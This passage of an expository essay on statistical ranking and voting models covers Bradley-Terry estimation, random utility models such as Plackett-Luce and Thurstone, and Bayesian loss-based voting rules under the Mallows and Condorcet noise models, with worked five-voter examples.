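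Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, work out what the data still determine. The fitted probability that alternative i beats alternative j depends on the chains of wins between them. It lies strictly between 0 and 1 if chains run in both directions, is exactly 1 if they run only from i to j, and is arbitrary if there is no chain either way. With C last on every ballot, A and B beat C with fitted probability 1, and A beats B with fitted probability 3/5.

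A connected graph is not enough for the results to determine the scores. If A beat C once, B beat C once and there were no other matches, the graph is connected and the scores are identifiable. But no chain of wins leads from A to B or from B to A, so any probability that A beats B fits the results equally well.

Butler and Whelan recommend finding these cases first, removing the comparisons whose outcomes are certain, and then fitting the model to the rest. Otherwise the software may run to its iteration limit and print a large number that depends on when it stopped.

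Such cases are common in sport. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives the example of the 2008 National Football League season, in which the Detroit Lions won no games. Researchers sometimes delete the cases that violate the condition. Newman removed three of 66 vervet monkeys from one dataset to satisfy it, and in another kept only the largest group of football nations that satisfied it. Such deletions are harmless when testing an algorithm's speed, but in a real ranking they could remove an unbeaten champion.

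### Penalties and priors

The alternative to deletion is to add something to the likelihood that discourages extreme scores. Yan adds a small number ε to the wins on both sides of every pair that has met. A unique finite estimate then exists if and only if the comparison graph is connected. An older method by Conner and Grant adds ε to all pairs, even those that never met, and the ranking can then depend on ε. In Yan's example, a beat b twice and lost once, a beat d once, and d beat c twice and lost once. The older method ranks them a, b, d, c when ε is 0.1 and a, d, b, c when ε is 0.5. Yan's method ranks them a, b, d, c for every value of ε tried, from 0.001 to 2.

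Yan also states that if Ford's condition already holds, the penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. This can't be true in general. Suppose a beat b in 3 of 4 comparisons, c beat b in 25 of 35, and a never met c. The maximum-likelihood strengths are 3 for a, 2.5 for c and 1 for b. With ε = 1 they become 2 for a and 2.36 for c, so c overtakes a. The change is arguably an improvement, since a was compared only four times.

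Where Ford's condition fails, the estimates depend largely on ε. When C is last on all five ballots, the votes are compatible with any small chance of C beating B. Yan's penalty puts that chance at 9% when ε is 0.5, 2% when it is 0.1 and 0.2% when it is 0.01.

A prior on the scores makes the assumption explicit. Newman observes that maximum likelihood in effect uses a flat prior, which puts almost all of its weight on enormous scores. He suggests treating each player's chance of beating an average player as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving each player two fictitious games, one win and one loss, against an opponent of strength 1. These games link every player to every other through that opponent, so a finite estimate always exists. Because the opponent's strength is fixed, the scores need no separate constraint. In the example with C last, C's chance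 of beating B is then 8%, and the odds of A over B fall from 1.5 to 1.36.

But adding the two fictitious games assumes something about how much alternatives differ. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (2017), the prior they create resembles a normal distribution of log-scores with variance of about 3.3. An alternative one standard deviation above the average would then beat an average one 86% of the time. That spread may be reasonable for a mixed field of chess players, but it is much too wide for professional baseball teams.

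*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) tests proposed priors against four requirements. As *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) lists them, the prior must stay the same when two items swap places, when wins and losses swap, and when an item is dropped from the list, and its total probability must be finite. Some well-known priors fail at least one of these requirements. Independent normal priors on the log-scores meet all four, as does a family of logistic-type curves that includes Newman's. A ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared log-scores from the log-likelihood, gives the same estimate as the normal prior.

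Azari Soufiani and colleagues remark that a prior seems hard to motivate in many social choice settings. A candidate might fairly ask why an election should include games that nobody played. On complete ballots the objection has little force if only the order matters. Newman's fictitious games add one win to every total, and their expected contribution rises with strength, so the argument that led to the Borda order goes through as before. The prior then affects only the distances. With uneven schedules it can also change the order, in the way that the example of a and c shows. (A prior also yields a full posterior, which decision theorists need for other reasons.)

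### How few comparisons are enough

With thousands of alternatives, comparing every pair is impractical. The standard analysis assumes that each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs has probability p of being compared, independently of the others. The chance that a given alternative is never compared is then about e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the expected number of isolated alternatives is about n e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls below 1 when p exceeds log n / n, and the comparison graph becomes connected around the same value. With 1,000 alternatives, this threshold is about 0.7%, at which each alternative is compared with about seven others on average.

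A finite estimate needs somewhat more comparisons. If all the alternatives are equally strong, the chance that a given one has no wins is about e⁻ⁿᵖᐟ², and ruling this out for all of them takes about 2 log n opponents each, or 14 when n is 1,000. Unequal strengths raise the number further, but the required p is still of order log n / n, with a larger constant.

Proving that the estimates are accurate took longer. The usual standard is uniform consistency, which means that the largest error in any score difference goes to zero as n grows. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) reviews the progress. Simons and Yao proved uniform consistency in 1999 for the case where every pair meets. A 2020 result reduced the requirement on p to (log n)³/n, or about 330 opponents each for 1,000 alternatives. In 2022 Chen, Gao and Zhang obtained error bounds with p of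 order log n / n, which is the best possible order because the graph becomes disconnected below it.

These results assume that all pairs are equally likely to meet, and real schedules are rarely like that. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove consistency on uneven graphs for the Plackett-Luce model, the extension of Bradley-Terry to full rankings, and allow comparisons of different sizes. For pairwise data, Han and colleagues now have a bound that applies to any fixed graph, as long as the true scores stay within a bounded range and the graph is well enough connected. Up to constants, the error in the estimated difference between i and j is at most

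√(R(i,j) log n) + (log n)²/λ.

Here R(i,j) is the effective resistance between i and j, which is the resistance between them across the whole network if each comparison is a one-ohm wire connecting two alternatives. Parallel routes lower this resistance, while long chains raise it. The spectral gap, λ, is small when the graph nearly splits into separate parts. The theorem requires λ to grow faster than (log n)².

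The resistance analogy also works for small examples, such as the earlier one with unequal schedules. There, the fit gave A odds of 8 to 1 over C from 30 comparisons between A and B and 300 between B and C. For standard errors, each comparison's conductance is p(1 − p), where p is now the fitted probability of a win, so the resistance is 0.15 between A and B and 0.02 between B and C. These add to 0.17, whose square root, 0.41, is the standard error of the log-odds of A over C. A 95% interval for the odds runs from about 3.6 to 18. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 30 comparisons between A and B, so another 300 between B and C would barely narrow the interval.

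Under the new bound, pairs in a random schedule can have very different chances of meeting, provided the smallest chance is somewhat more than (log n)² / n, where n is the number of alternatives. There is no limit on how often the most frequently compared pairs meet. Earlier theorems for uneven schedules needed extra conditions, for example on how much the number of opponents could vary. However, the new minimum is stricter than log n / n, since for 1,000 alternatives (log n)² is about 48 and log n is about 7. Confidence intervals require still stronger conditions, and Han and colleagues note that the usual normal approximation can fail on a badly unbalanced graph, even a highly connected one.

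The constants in such theorems are too loose for planning a study. In education, where assessors pick the better of two pieces of student work, Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 datasets that found about ten comparisons per piece are generally enough for a reliable scale.

### What the scores leave out

Even with unlimited comparisons, the scores don't measure absolute worth. If five people rank three bad restaurants, the best of them may get a high score and still be a bad restaurant. Detecting this would require including an alternative of known value, such as eating at home. The same is true of reward models, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all the responses to one prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, so a response with reward 3 to one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with reward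 1 to another.

The scores also do not measure how much anyone cares. A large gap between two options means that people choose consistently between them. If everyone prefers £101 to £100, the fitted gap is infinite, although the difference is trivial. Multiplying one voter's utilities by a hundred leaves that voter's ballot unchanged, so the ballots cannot show how strong one person's preference is compared with another's. In the five-voter example, the fitted scores are the same whether the two voters who put A last dislike it slightly or would be ruined if it won.

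## Second view: let the data choose among random utility models

A second group treats the shape of the noise as a hypothesis about voters and tests it on their ballots, rather than assuming the logistic curve. Azari Soufiani and colleagues set out this view for voting in 2012. They fit models with different kinds of noise, compare how well each one predicts the ballots, and rank the alternatives by their estimated average utilities. Bradley-Terry is then one member of the large family of random utility models, which goes back to Thurstone's work on perception in 1927 and Luce's on choice in 1959. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden turned these models into a practical tool for studying consumer decisions.

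### The general model

In a random utility model, each alternative a has an average utility u(a). A voter draws a utility for each alternative, equal to its average plus independent noise, and ranks the alternatives from the highest draw to the lowest. As in the Bradley-Terry model, voters reverse two alternatives more often when their average utilities are close. Unlike in Condorcet's noise model, one voter's verdicts cannot form a cycle, because each ballot ranks the alternatives by their drawn utilities.

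Write fA, fB and fC for the probability densities of the three utilities. The probability of the ballot A, B, C is

∫∫∫ fA(x) fB(y) fC(z) dx dy dz, taken over all x > y > z.

C's utility z can take any value, B's must lie above z, and A's must lie above B's. With m alternatives, the integral consists of m nested integrals. Voters draw their utilities independently, so the likelihood of a profile is the product of these integrals over all the ballots.

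The noise can represent differences in taste instead of error. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that a model of one person who draws new utilities at each choice is formally equivalent to a model of a population whose tastes differ from person to person but never change. The amount of noise can also vary between voters, as in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), where more reliable voters have less of it.

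### Gumbel noise gives Plackett-Luce

For most noise distributions, the integral has no simple solution. The main exception is the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. If alternative a has Gumbel noise and strength γ(a) = exp(u(a)), its utility is below x with probability exp(−γ(a) exp(−x)).

To find the probability of a ballot, replace each utility X by T = exp(−X). The highest utility becomes the smallest T. The probability that T exceeds t is exp(−γ(a) t), which is the rule for the waiting time of an alarm that goes off at random at rate γ(a). So the voter in effect starts one alarm per alternative and ranks the alternatives in the order in which the alarms ring. The probability that A rings first is its share of the total rate. Such alarms have no memory, so after A has rung, B and C continue as if they had just started. The probability of the ballot A, B,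 C is therefore

γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B) + γ(C)) × γ(B) / (γ(B) + γ(C)).

In the Plackett-Luce model, a voter picks the best alternative, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability that A ranks above B does not depend on C. As in the Bradley-Terry model, it equals γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B)), where γ(A) and γ(B) are the positive weights the model gives A and B.

For the five voters, the best-fitting Plackett-Luce strengths are 1 for B, 0.61 for A and 0.28 for C. The pairwise fit gave 0.74 for A and 0.21 for C. Han and Xu's consistency theorem covers both methods, but their estimates can differ on five ballots. Neither fit describes these ballots well. Plackett-Luce gives A a 32% chance of first place, although three of the five voters put it there, and its most probable ballot is B, A, C, which nobody cast.

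McFadden also states a converse, which needs choices from three or more alternatives. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every alternative, only Gumbel noise (which he calls Weibull) leads to these choice probabilities. Hamilton and colleagues include a derivation in which each utility follows an exponential distribution with mean γ(a), and pairs again follow Bradley-Terry exactly. But with strengths of 2, 1 and 1, the strongest alternative comes first 53% of the time in that model and 50% of the time in Plackett-Luce. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish the two models, however many are collected, so using data to choose the noise sometimes requires full rankings.

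### Normal noise gives Thurstone's model

Thurstone assumed normal noise. The difference between two independent normal utilities is also normal, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, so A beats B with probability

Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) ),

where σ(A)² is the variance of A's noise and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the simplest version all the variances are equal.

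Hamilton and colleagues report a psychological argument that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967 for choosing between the normal and Gumbel distributions. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, it is approximately normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is their maximum, it approaches a Gumbel or a related distribution, which leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Few voters could say which case describes them, but the choice hardly matters for pairwise comparisons because the two models give very similar probabilities.

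### Luce's choice axiom and the two buses

Plackett-Luce can also be derived without assuming utilities, from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If people choose A, B and C from a full menu with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then without C they must choose A with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If we define each option's strength as the probability that people choose it from the full menu, then the probability that they choose it from a smaller menu is its share of the total strength on that menu. A voter who chooses a first place this way, then a second from the remaining options, and so on down the ballot, follows the Plackett-Luce model.

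The standard objection, which McFadden credits to Gerard Debreu in 1960, is that some options are near-copies of others. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit models*, gives an example with commuters. A car and a bus take equally long, and half the commuters choose each. The bus company then paints some buses red and the rest blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so the car should keep its half and each colour of bus should get a quarter. But the model treats these as three equally good options and gives each a third. The same problem arises when an option is removed. Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, starts with 50% of travellers on a train and 25% on each colour of bus. If the blue buses stop running, we would expect travellers to split evenly between train and bus, but the model predicts that twice as many will take the train.

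Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise does not help. If three options have the same average utility and independent noise from the same distribution, then by symmetry each comes first a third of the time and all six rankings are equally likely, whatever the distribution. Two of the six rankings put the car between the buses, so the model predicts that a third of commuters will rank the car above one colour of bus and below the other. McFadden concludes that any model has this problem if its predictions depend only on the options' average utilities and not on how similar the options are.

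The remedy is to let the noise be correlated, so that a person who draws a high utility for the red bus also tends to draw a high one for the blue bus. Wise and Hausman (1978) proposed a model of this kind with normally distributed noise in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden instead applied the logit formula to groups of similar alternatives.

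The 2012 models keep the noise independent. With one car and two buses, they can still give the right answer, that half of commuters drive, if the car's variance is very large and the buses' variances are tiny. Both buses then stay near the common average, and the car lands above them half the time. But if the car also comes in two colours, the two independent cars both land below the buses only a quarter of the time, so the model predicts that 75% of commuters will drive. The same problem arises in an election where several candidates have nearly the same platform.

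### When the best fit is easy to find

Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove two main results for models in which the shape of each alternative's noise is fixed and only the averages are unknown. The first is that the log-likelihood is concave in the averages if every noise density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upwards. An algorithm that keeps increasing the likelihood then cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. For normal noise the logarithm is −x²/2 plus a constant, and for Gumbel noise it is −x − exp(−x), so both qualify. The variances may differ between alternatives, as long as they are fixed in advance.

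The combinations of averages and noise values that produce a given ballot form a convex region, because the ballot only requires certain sums of an average and its noise to exceed others, and these conditions are linear. The ballot's probability is the integral of the noise density over this region. If the density is log-concave, a theorem of András Prékopa implies that this probability is a log-concave function of the averages. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the ballots' probabilities, so it is a sum of concave functions and therefore concave.

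The second is that the best fits are bounded exactly when Ford's condition holds. There may still be more than one best fit. If two of them ranked a pair in opposite orders, some mixture of the two would give that pair equal averages, and by concavity the mixture would also be a best fit. So if no best fit contains a tie, all best fits give the same ranking.

The paper lists normal, Gumbel, Laplace and Cauchy noise as examples to which its results apply. This is a mistake for Cauchy noise, which is not log-concave. The logarithm of its density is −log(1 + x²) plus a constant, which bends upwards once x is more than 1 from the centre. The conclusion of the result that assumes log-concavity fails too, even for a single ballot on two alternatives. If a's average exceeds b's by a large amount d, the probability that a voter ranks b first is roughly proportional to 1/d, so its logarithm is roughly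 −log d plus a constant, which also bends upwards. The result on boundedness doesn't need log-concavity and does cover Cauchy noise.

### The Monte Carlo EM algorithm

Concavity does not help if nobody can calculate the likelihood. McFadden wrote in 1976 that the normal model was impractical for more than four alternatives because of its integrals. The 2012 paper avoids them with a Monte Carlo version of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which treats the voters' utilities as missing data. If we could see the utilities, and the noise were normal with a known variance, the best estimate of each average would simply be the mean of that alternative's utilities over all voters. We see only their order, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the utilities and updating the averages:

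1. Start with a guess for every average.
2. For each voter, choose utilities that agree with the ballot. Pick a position on the ballot at random and redraw that alternative's utility from its current distribution, cut off at the utilities of its two neighbours. If a voter who ranks A, B, C currently has utilities of 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, a new value for B must lie between −0.5 and 1.2. Repeat this many times.
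3. Average the draws to estimate each voter's expected utility for each alternative. Averaging several draws at each position makes this estimate more precise, and using only some of the successive draws reduces the correlation between them.
4. Set each alternative's new average to the mean of these expected utilities over all voters, and return to step 2.

If all the averages start at 0 and all the variances are 1, the expected utilities of first, second and third place in the first round are 0.85, 0 and −0.85. Among the five voters, A has three first places and two last places, so its new average is 0.17. B's is 0.34 and C's is −0.51. These averages necessarily give the Borda order, because the expected utilities of the three places are equally spaced. In later rounds a place no longer has a fixed value, since a voter's expected utilities also depend on the current averages.

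In simulations with 5 or 10 alternatives, at most three rounds and 4,000 draws were usually enough to infer the order. The method is slow on real ballots. It takes 13.3 seconds per voter for 100 rounds, or about an hour for an election with 280 voters.

### The 2012 experiments

Azari Soufiani and colleagues used two sets of real ballots. One contains 5,000 people's rankings of 10 kinds of sushi. The other is from an election with 280 votes and 15 candidates, in which many voters ranked only some of the candidates. The researchers placed unranked candidates below the ranked ones.

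The first test on the election fixed all variances at 1 and checked whether part of the data gives the same ranking as the whole. Rankings from half the votes had an average Kendall correlation of a little over 0.4 with the ranking from all the votes. This measure is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 30% of pairs were reversed. The paper calls this a fair estimate, which seems too favorable.

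The main test compared Plackett-Luce with a normal model in which each alternative has its own variance as well as its own average. The researchers fitted both models to random samples of 10 to 50 votes, then calculated the probability that each fitted model assigned to 100 other votes. They also compared the models by AIC and BIC, two scores that reward fit and penalise extra parameters, with BIC penalising them more heavily at these sample sizes. The table shows the normal model's advantage, with standard deviations in brackets.

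| measure | sushi, 10 votes fitted | sushi, 50 votes fitted | election, 10 votes fitted | election, 50 votes fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log-likelihood, same votes | 8.8 (4.2) | 22.6 (6.3) | 9.4 (10.6) | 44.8 (15.8) |
| log-likelihood, 100 held-out votes | −56.1 (89.5) | 40.1 (5.1) | 91.3 (103.8) | 87.4 (30.5) |
| AIC | 7.6 (8.4) | 35.2 (12.6) | 8.8 (21.2) | 79.6 (31.6) |
| BIC | −5.4 (8.4) | 6.1 (12.6) | −4.2 (21.2) | 50.5 (31.6) |

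With 10 votes the results are too noisy to favour either model. With 50 votes the normal model predicts new ballots clearly better. Its gain of 40.1 over 100 sushi votes means that it makes a typical ballot about 1.5 times as probable as Plackett-Luce does, and for the election gain of 87.4 the factor is about 2.4. The BIC gain on sushi is half a standard deviation, so it is not significant.

The AIC figures look too favourable to the normal model. On the sushi data this model has ten extra parameters, one variance for each kind of sushi, and the published BIC figures penalise all ten. The usual AIC penalty for ten parameters is 20, but the published AIC figures subtract only 10. With the full penalty, the sushi gain at 50 votes falls from 35.2 to 25.2, which is still two standard deviations above zero. The held-out results are better evidence because they do not depend on a penalty.

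There are two reasons for caution about the normal model's win. First, its variances were free, so the concavity theorem's guarantee does not apply, as Azari Soufiani and colleagues acknowledge, and the algorithm may have stopped at a local maximum that was not the global one. Second, the test changed both the shape of the noise and whether each alternative could have its own variance. Rodríguez notes that independent normal noise with equal variances gives results very similar to the logit model, so most of the gain probably came from the free variances. Testing a Gumbel model with free variances would have helped separate the two effects.

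### Later work on fitting and comparison

*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) gives a faster way to fit normal models with fixed variances. The method breaks each ranking into pairs and chooses the average utilities that maximise the sum of the logarithms of the pairwise probabilities. Each probability is a single value of Φ, so no simulation is needed. Zhao and Xia also prove that the best fit is unique when the comparisons connect all the alternatives and Ford's condition holds.

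The pairs that can be used depend on the noise. Under Plackett-Luce it is enough to compare the top alternative on each ballot with all the others, because the ratio of how often A and B come first, γ(A)/γ(B), equals the odds that A beats B. Under normal noise these two ratios generally differ, and Zhao and Xia prove that the estimates converge to the truth only if every pair of positions on the ballot has equal weight. In simulations with 10 alternatives and 50,000 trials, their method was faster and more accurate than one that Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia published in 2014. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) gives conditions under which estimates of Thurstone's scores in the normal model are approximately normal when the number of alternatives is large.

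The same choice of curve arises in training language models on human preferences. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares the method's logistic training loss with a version based on the normal curve. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) give a test for whether any set of scores fits pairwise data under a given curve. On chatbot comparisons, the logistic and normal curves both fit worse as more chatbots are included.

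### What a free variance captures

Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, examined the source of the normal model's advantage. They fitted the normal, Plackett-Luce and Mallows models to all 5,000 sushi rankings. In the Mallows model, a vote's probability falls by a constant factor for each pair it orders differently from a true ranking. The normal model matched the observed pairwise frequencies much more closely than the other two. With 20 parameters and 5,000 rankings, overfitting is not a serious worry.

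Sea urchin had the largest variance and tuna roll the smallest. People tend to love or hate sea urchin, while they consistently find tuna roll average. A large variance pulls an alternative's chances towards 50% against every opponent, so sea urchin can do relatively well against the favourites and relatively badly against cucumber roll, which hardly anyone likes. Plackett-Luce cannot represent this, because the stronger of two alternatives always has a better chance against any third.

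Mao and colleagues also studied two tasks with correct answers. People ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them, or four pictures by the number of dots. Each task had four levels of difficulty and 3,200 rankings in total. The normal model again fitted best, but the variances were closer to equal than for sushi. This would be expected if the large differences in variance for sushi come from divided tastes, which the puzzles and dots do not involve.

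Free variances can also change the winner. In the five-voter example, suppose B and C have averages of 0 and −4, each with variance 1, while A, the divisive alternative, has an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 100. The model then gives the ballot A, B, C a probability of about 60% and B, C, A about 38%, close to the observed 60% and 40%. The fit gets arbitrarily close to the observed shares as C's average falls and A's average and standard deviation grow much faster, so no finite best fit exists, even though Ford's condition holds. In the limit, the likelihood is nearly 80 times that of the best Plackett-Luce fit.

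This model ranks A first. Any normal model that matches the 3 to 2 majority for A over B must also rank A above B, because one normal utility exceeds another more than half the time only if its average is higher. Five ballots are far too few to estimate variances, but five thousand ballots in the same proportions could give the same result. Sorting by average utility would then elect A, which 40% of the voters put last, over B, which no voter put last.

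## Third view: choose the decision with the smallest expected loss

In the last example, sorting by average utility elected A. A group that mainly wants to avoid a winner whom many people rank last should elect B instead. It can keep the same model and estimated scores and change only how it uses the scores to choose a winner.

In 2014, Azari Soufiani and colleagues based a method for designing voting rules on this distinction. They specified the noise model, the possible decisions and the loss, and then derived the rule. Earlier researchers, such as Conitzer and Sandholm, had mostly started with familiar rules and asked which were maximum likelihood estimators for some noise model. The statistician Abraham Wald set out the general theory behind the method in a 1950 book. The method's main forerunner in voting is Young's 1988 proposal to elect the alternative most likely to be the best.

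### A model, a set of decisions and a loss

The noise model consists of a set of possible truths and, for each truth θ, the probability of every possible ballot. Voters cast their ballots independently given the truth. The group also has a set of possible decisions, and a loss function L(θ, d) that gives the cost of decision d when θ is true. With a prior over the truths, a profile P gives a posterior, and the expected loss of d is

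R(P, d) = Σ Pr(θ | P) × L(θ, d), summed over all truths θ.

The Bayes estimator chooses the decision that minimizes this sum. If several decisions tie, it returns all of them, and the loss of a set of joint winners is the average of their individual losses.

Maximum likelihood is the special case in which the decision is a guess at the truth, the loss is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for any other, and the prior is uniform. The expected loss of guessing d is 1 − Pr(d | P), so the best guess is the truth with the highest posterior probability. Under a uniform prior, this is also the truth with the highest likelihood. The argument needs a finite or countable list of possible truths. Bradley-Terry scores can take any real value, so if their posterior is continuous, every exact guess has probability 0 of being correct and all guesses have the same expected loss.

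Stated this way, maximum likelihood looks like an odd choice for many elections. It assigns the same loss to a ranking with one pair reversed as to a ranking that is completely reversed. It also penalizes mistakes about third and fourth place, even when the group needs only a winner.

The decision can differ in kind from the truth, as when the truth is a ranking and the decision is a single winner, a committee or a shortlist. *Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato 2011) sets out nearly the same method in terms of maximising expected utility. One of its examples is approval voting, in which voters tick every candidate they find acceptable. In this example, each candidate is either competent or not, with the same prior probability for all of them. Each voter judges each candidate separately and is wrong with some probability below one half. The group loses 1 if it appoints an incompetent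 candidate and 0 otherwise. A candidate's posterior probability of being competent rises with the number of ticks, so the best decision is to appoint the candidate with the most ticks.

### The Mallows and Condorcet noise models

The 2014 paper applies the method to two noise models. In the Mallows model the truth is a ranking W, and the probability of a ballot V is

Pr(V | W) = φ^d(V,W) / Z,

where d(V,W) is the number of pairs that V and W order differently, φ is the dispersion, between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three alternatives, two rankings differ from the truth on one pair, two differ on two pairs and one differs on all three, so Z = 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³. If φ is 0.5, a voter reports the true ranking 38% of the time and its exact reverse 5% of the time.

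The probability of a profile is the product of the probabilities of its ballots, so it is proportional to φ raised to the total number of disagreements. Because φ is always below 1, the most probable ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the Kemeny ranking.

The Condorcet noise model uses the same formula, but the truth may be any set of pairwise verdicts, including a cycle in which a is above b, b above c and c above a. A voter in effect judges each pair separately and gets it right with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 2/3 when φ is 0.5.

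The correct comparisons can form a cycle when people judge alternatives on several qualities at once, as Elkind and Shah point out in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* (2014). Suppose cars a, b and c rank in the order abc on price, bca on safety and cab on comfort. Then a is better than b on two of the three qualities, b is better than c on two, and c is better than a on two. If "better" means better on most qualities, the correct comparisons form a cycle. Azari Soufiani and colleagues give another case, in which the voters' own preferences are cyclic but the ballot accepts only rankings.

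### How likely is each alternative to be the best?

The top loss is 0 if the winner is above every other alternative in the truth, and 1 otherwise. The expected loss of electing c is one minus the probability that c is best, so the Bayes estimator is Young's rule.

In the Condorcet noise model this probability has a simple formula. On a single pair, as before, the ratio of the two likelihoods is p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin, where p is a voter's accuracy, and here p/(1 − p) equals 1/φ. Under a uniform prior over all sets of verdicts, knowing the true order of one pair reveals nothing about any other pair, so we can apply Bayes' rule to each pair separately. This gives

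Pr(c is above b | P) = 1 / (1 + φ^w(c,b)),

where w(c,b) is the margin. For c to be best it must be above every other alternative, so

Pr(c is best | P) = the product, over all b other than c, of 1 / (1 + φ^w(c,b)).

Elkind and Shah found the same result independently. With 20 alternatives, the calculation takes 19 factors for each alternative, or 380 in all, which a computer multiplies instantly.

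The 2014 paper allows only rankings as ballots, but computes its constant Z by summing over all sets of verdicts, including cyclic ones. The formula is exact if voters could have reported a cycle but none did. If voters with cyclic judgements must start again until they reach a ranking, Z depends on whether the truth is cyclic, and the pairs no longer separate exactly.

In the Mallows model, the pairs cannot be treated separately, because if a is above b and b is above c, then a must be above c. One therefore has to add up the probabilities of whole rankings. With 20 alternatives, about 10¹⁷ rankings (19!) put any given alternative first. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so even a method that avoids listing all these rankings cannot solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

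Their proof relies on copying ballots. If every voter's ballot appears t times, all the disagreements are multiplied by t, which has the same effect as replacing φ by φ to the power t. Once that number is below 1/m!, where m is the number of alternatives, all the worse rankings together cannot outweigh a single best one. The alternative most likely to be best must then be at the top of a Kemeny ranking. With five alternatives and φ = 0.6, ten copies are enough. A fast method for the Mallows rule would therefore also find Kemeny winners fast, and that problem was already known to be NP-hard. (The full proof adds two auxiliary alternatives, so that a single yes-or-no answer settles whether a given alternative is a Kemeny winner.)

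The result concerns large numbers of alternatives. With three, the whole calculation fits on a few lines.

### The five voters under different losses

For the five voters, the two rankings with A first have 4 and 9 disagreements with the ballots, and the two with B first have 5 and 6. In the Mallows model, A is therefore more likely than B to be best when

φ⁴ + φ⁹ > φ⁵ + φ⁶.

Dividing by φ⁴ and factorising turns this into φ + φ³ < 1, which holds when φ is below about 0.682. Above that value B is more likely than A to be best, even though A is the Condorcet winner and the Kemeny ranking A, B, C is the most probable ranking at every φ. This happens because the two next most probable rankings both put B first, and in noisy data their combined probability exceeds that of A, B, C.

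The Condorcet noise model has the same threshold. A's margins are 1 and 1, and B's are −1 and 5, so A is more likely to be best when

1/(1 + φ)² > φ/(1 + φ) × 1/(1 + φ⁵),

which again reduces to φ + φ³ < 1.

*Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules* (Xia, 2016) studies another loss, the number of alternatives that are truly above the winner. Under this Borda loss, electing the second best of ten alternatives gives a loss of 1 and electing the worst gives a loss of 9, whereas the top loss is 1 in both cases. In the Condorcet noise model the rule is again easy to compute. The expected number of alternatives below c is the sum of the pairwise probabilities 1/(1 + φ^w(c,b)) over all other alternatives b. The rule elects the alternative with the largest sum, whereas the rule for the top loss uses the product of the same probabilities.

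The next table gives the results for the five voters in the Condorcet noise model.

| φ | voter accuracy on a pair | chance A is best | chance B is best | expected number above A | expected number above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 44% | 32% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 62.5% | 39% | 35% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 59% | 34.6% | 35.3% | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Under the Borda loss, the best choice changes from A to B at a φ of about 0.531. At φ = 0.6, the same ballots and model therefore lead to A if every alternative except the best counts as an equal loss, and to B if a near miss counts as a smaller loss than a bad one. A is more likely than B to be best, but also much more likely to be worst. The probability that C is truly above A is 37.5%, compared with only 7% for C above B.

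The chances of being best don't add up to 100% because the truth may be a cycle, which has no best alternative. With three alternatives, this doesn't affect the choice of winner. If the truth is a cycle, the top loss is 1 whichever alternative wins, and so is the Borda loss, because each alternative has exactly one other above it. Cycles therefore raise every alternative's expected loss equally, which is why the thresholds of 0.682 and 0.531 are the same in the Mallows model. With four or more alternatives, the two models can disagree.

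The loss also matters when the group needs a whole ranking. If the loss is the number of wrongly ordered pairs, the ranking with the smallest expected loss in the Mallows model is A, B, C for φ up to about 0.71 and B, A, C for larger φ. In the Condorcet noise model it is A, B, C at every φ, because only the votes on a pair are evidence about its order.

These thresholds depend heavily on the number of voters. If thirty voters have the ballot A, B, C and twenty have B, C, A, all the margins are ten times as large, so each threshold is the tenth root of the old one. The top loss and the Borda loss now give different winners only when φ is between 0.939 and 0.962, which means that voters judge a pair correctly between 51.0% and 51.6% of the time. If voters are more accurate than that, A wins under both losses.

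### Very reliable and very unreliable voters

When φ is close to 0, voters rarely make mistakes, so any lead is strong evidence. In the Condorcet noise model, the factor 1/(1 + φ^w) is then close to 1 for a pairwise win and, for a defeat, close to φ raised to the size of the margin. Minimizing the top loss therefore elects the alternative whose defeats have the smallest total margin. Under the Borda loss, each win counts as almost 1, each tie as one half and each defeat as almost 0, which is nearly Arthur Copeland's rule. At any positive φ, the Borda loss usually breaks ties that Copeland's rule leaves. In the Mallows model, minimizing the top loss elects an alternative at the top of a Kemeny ranking, by the copying argument.

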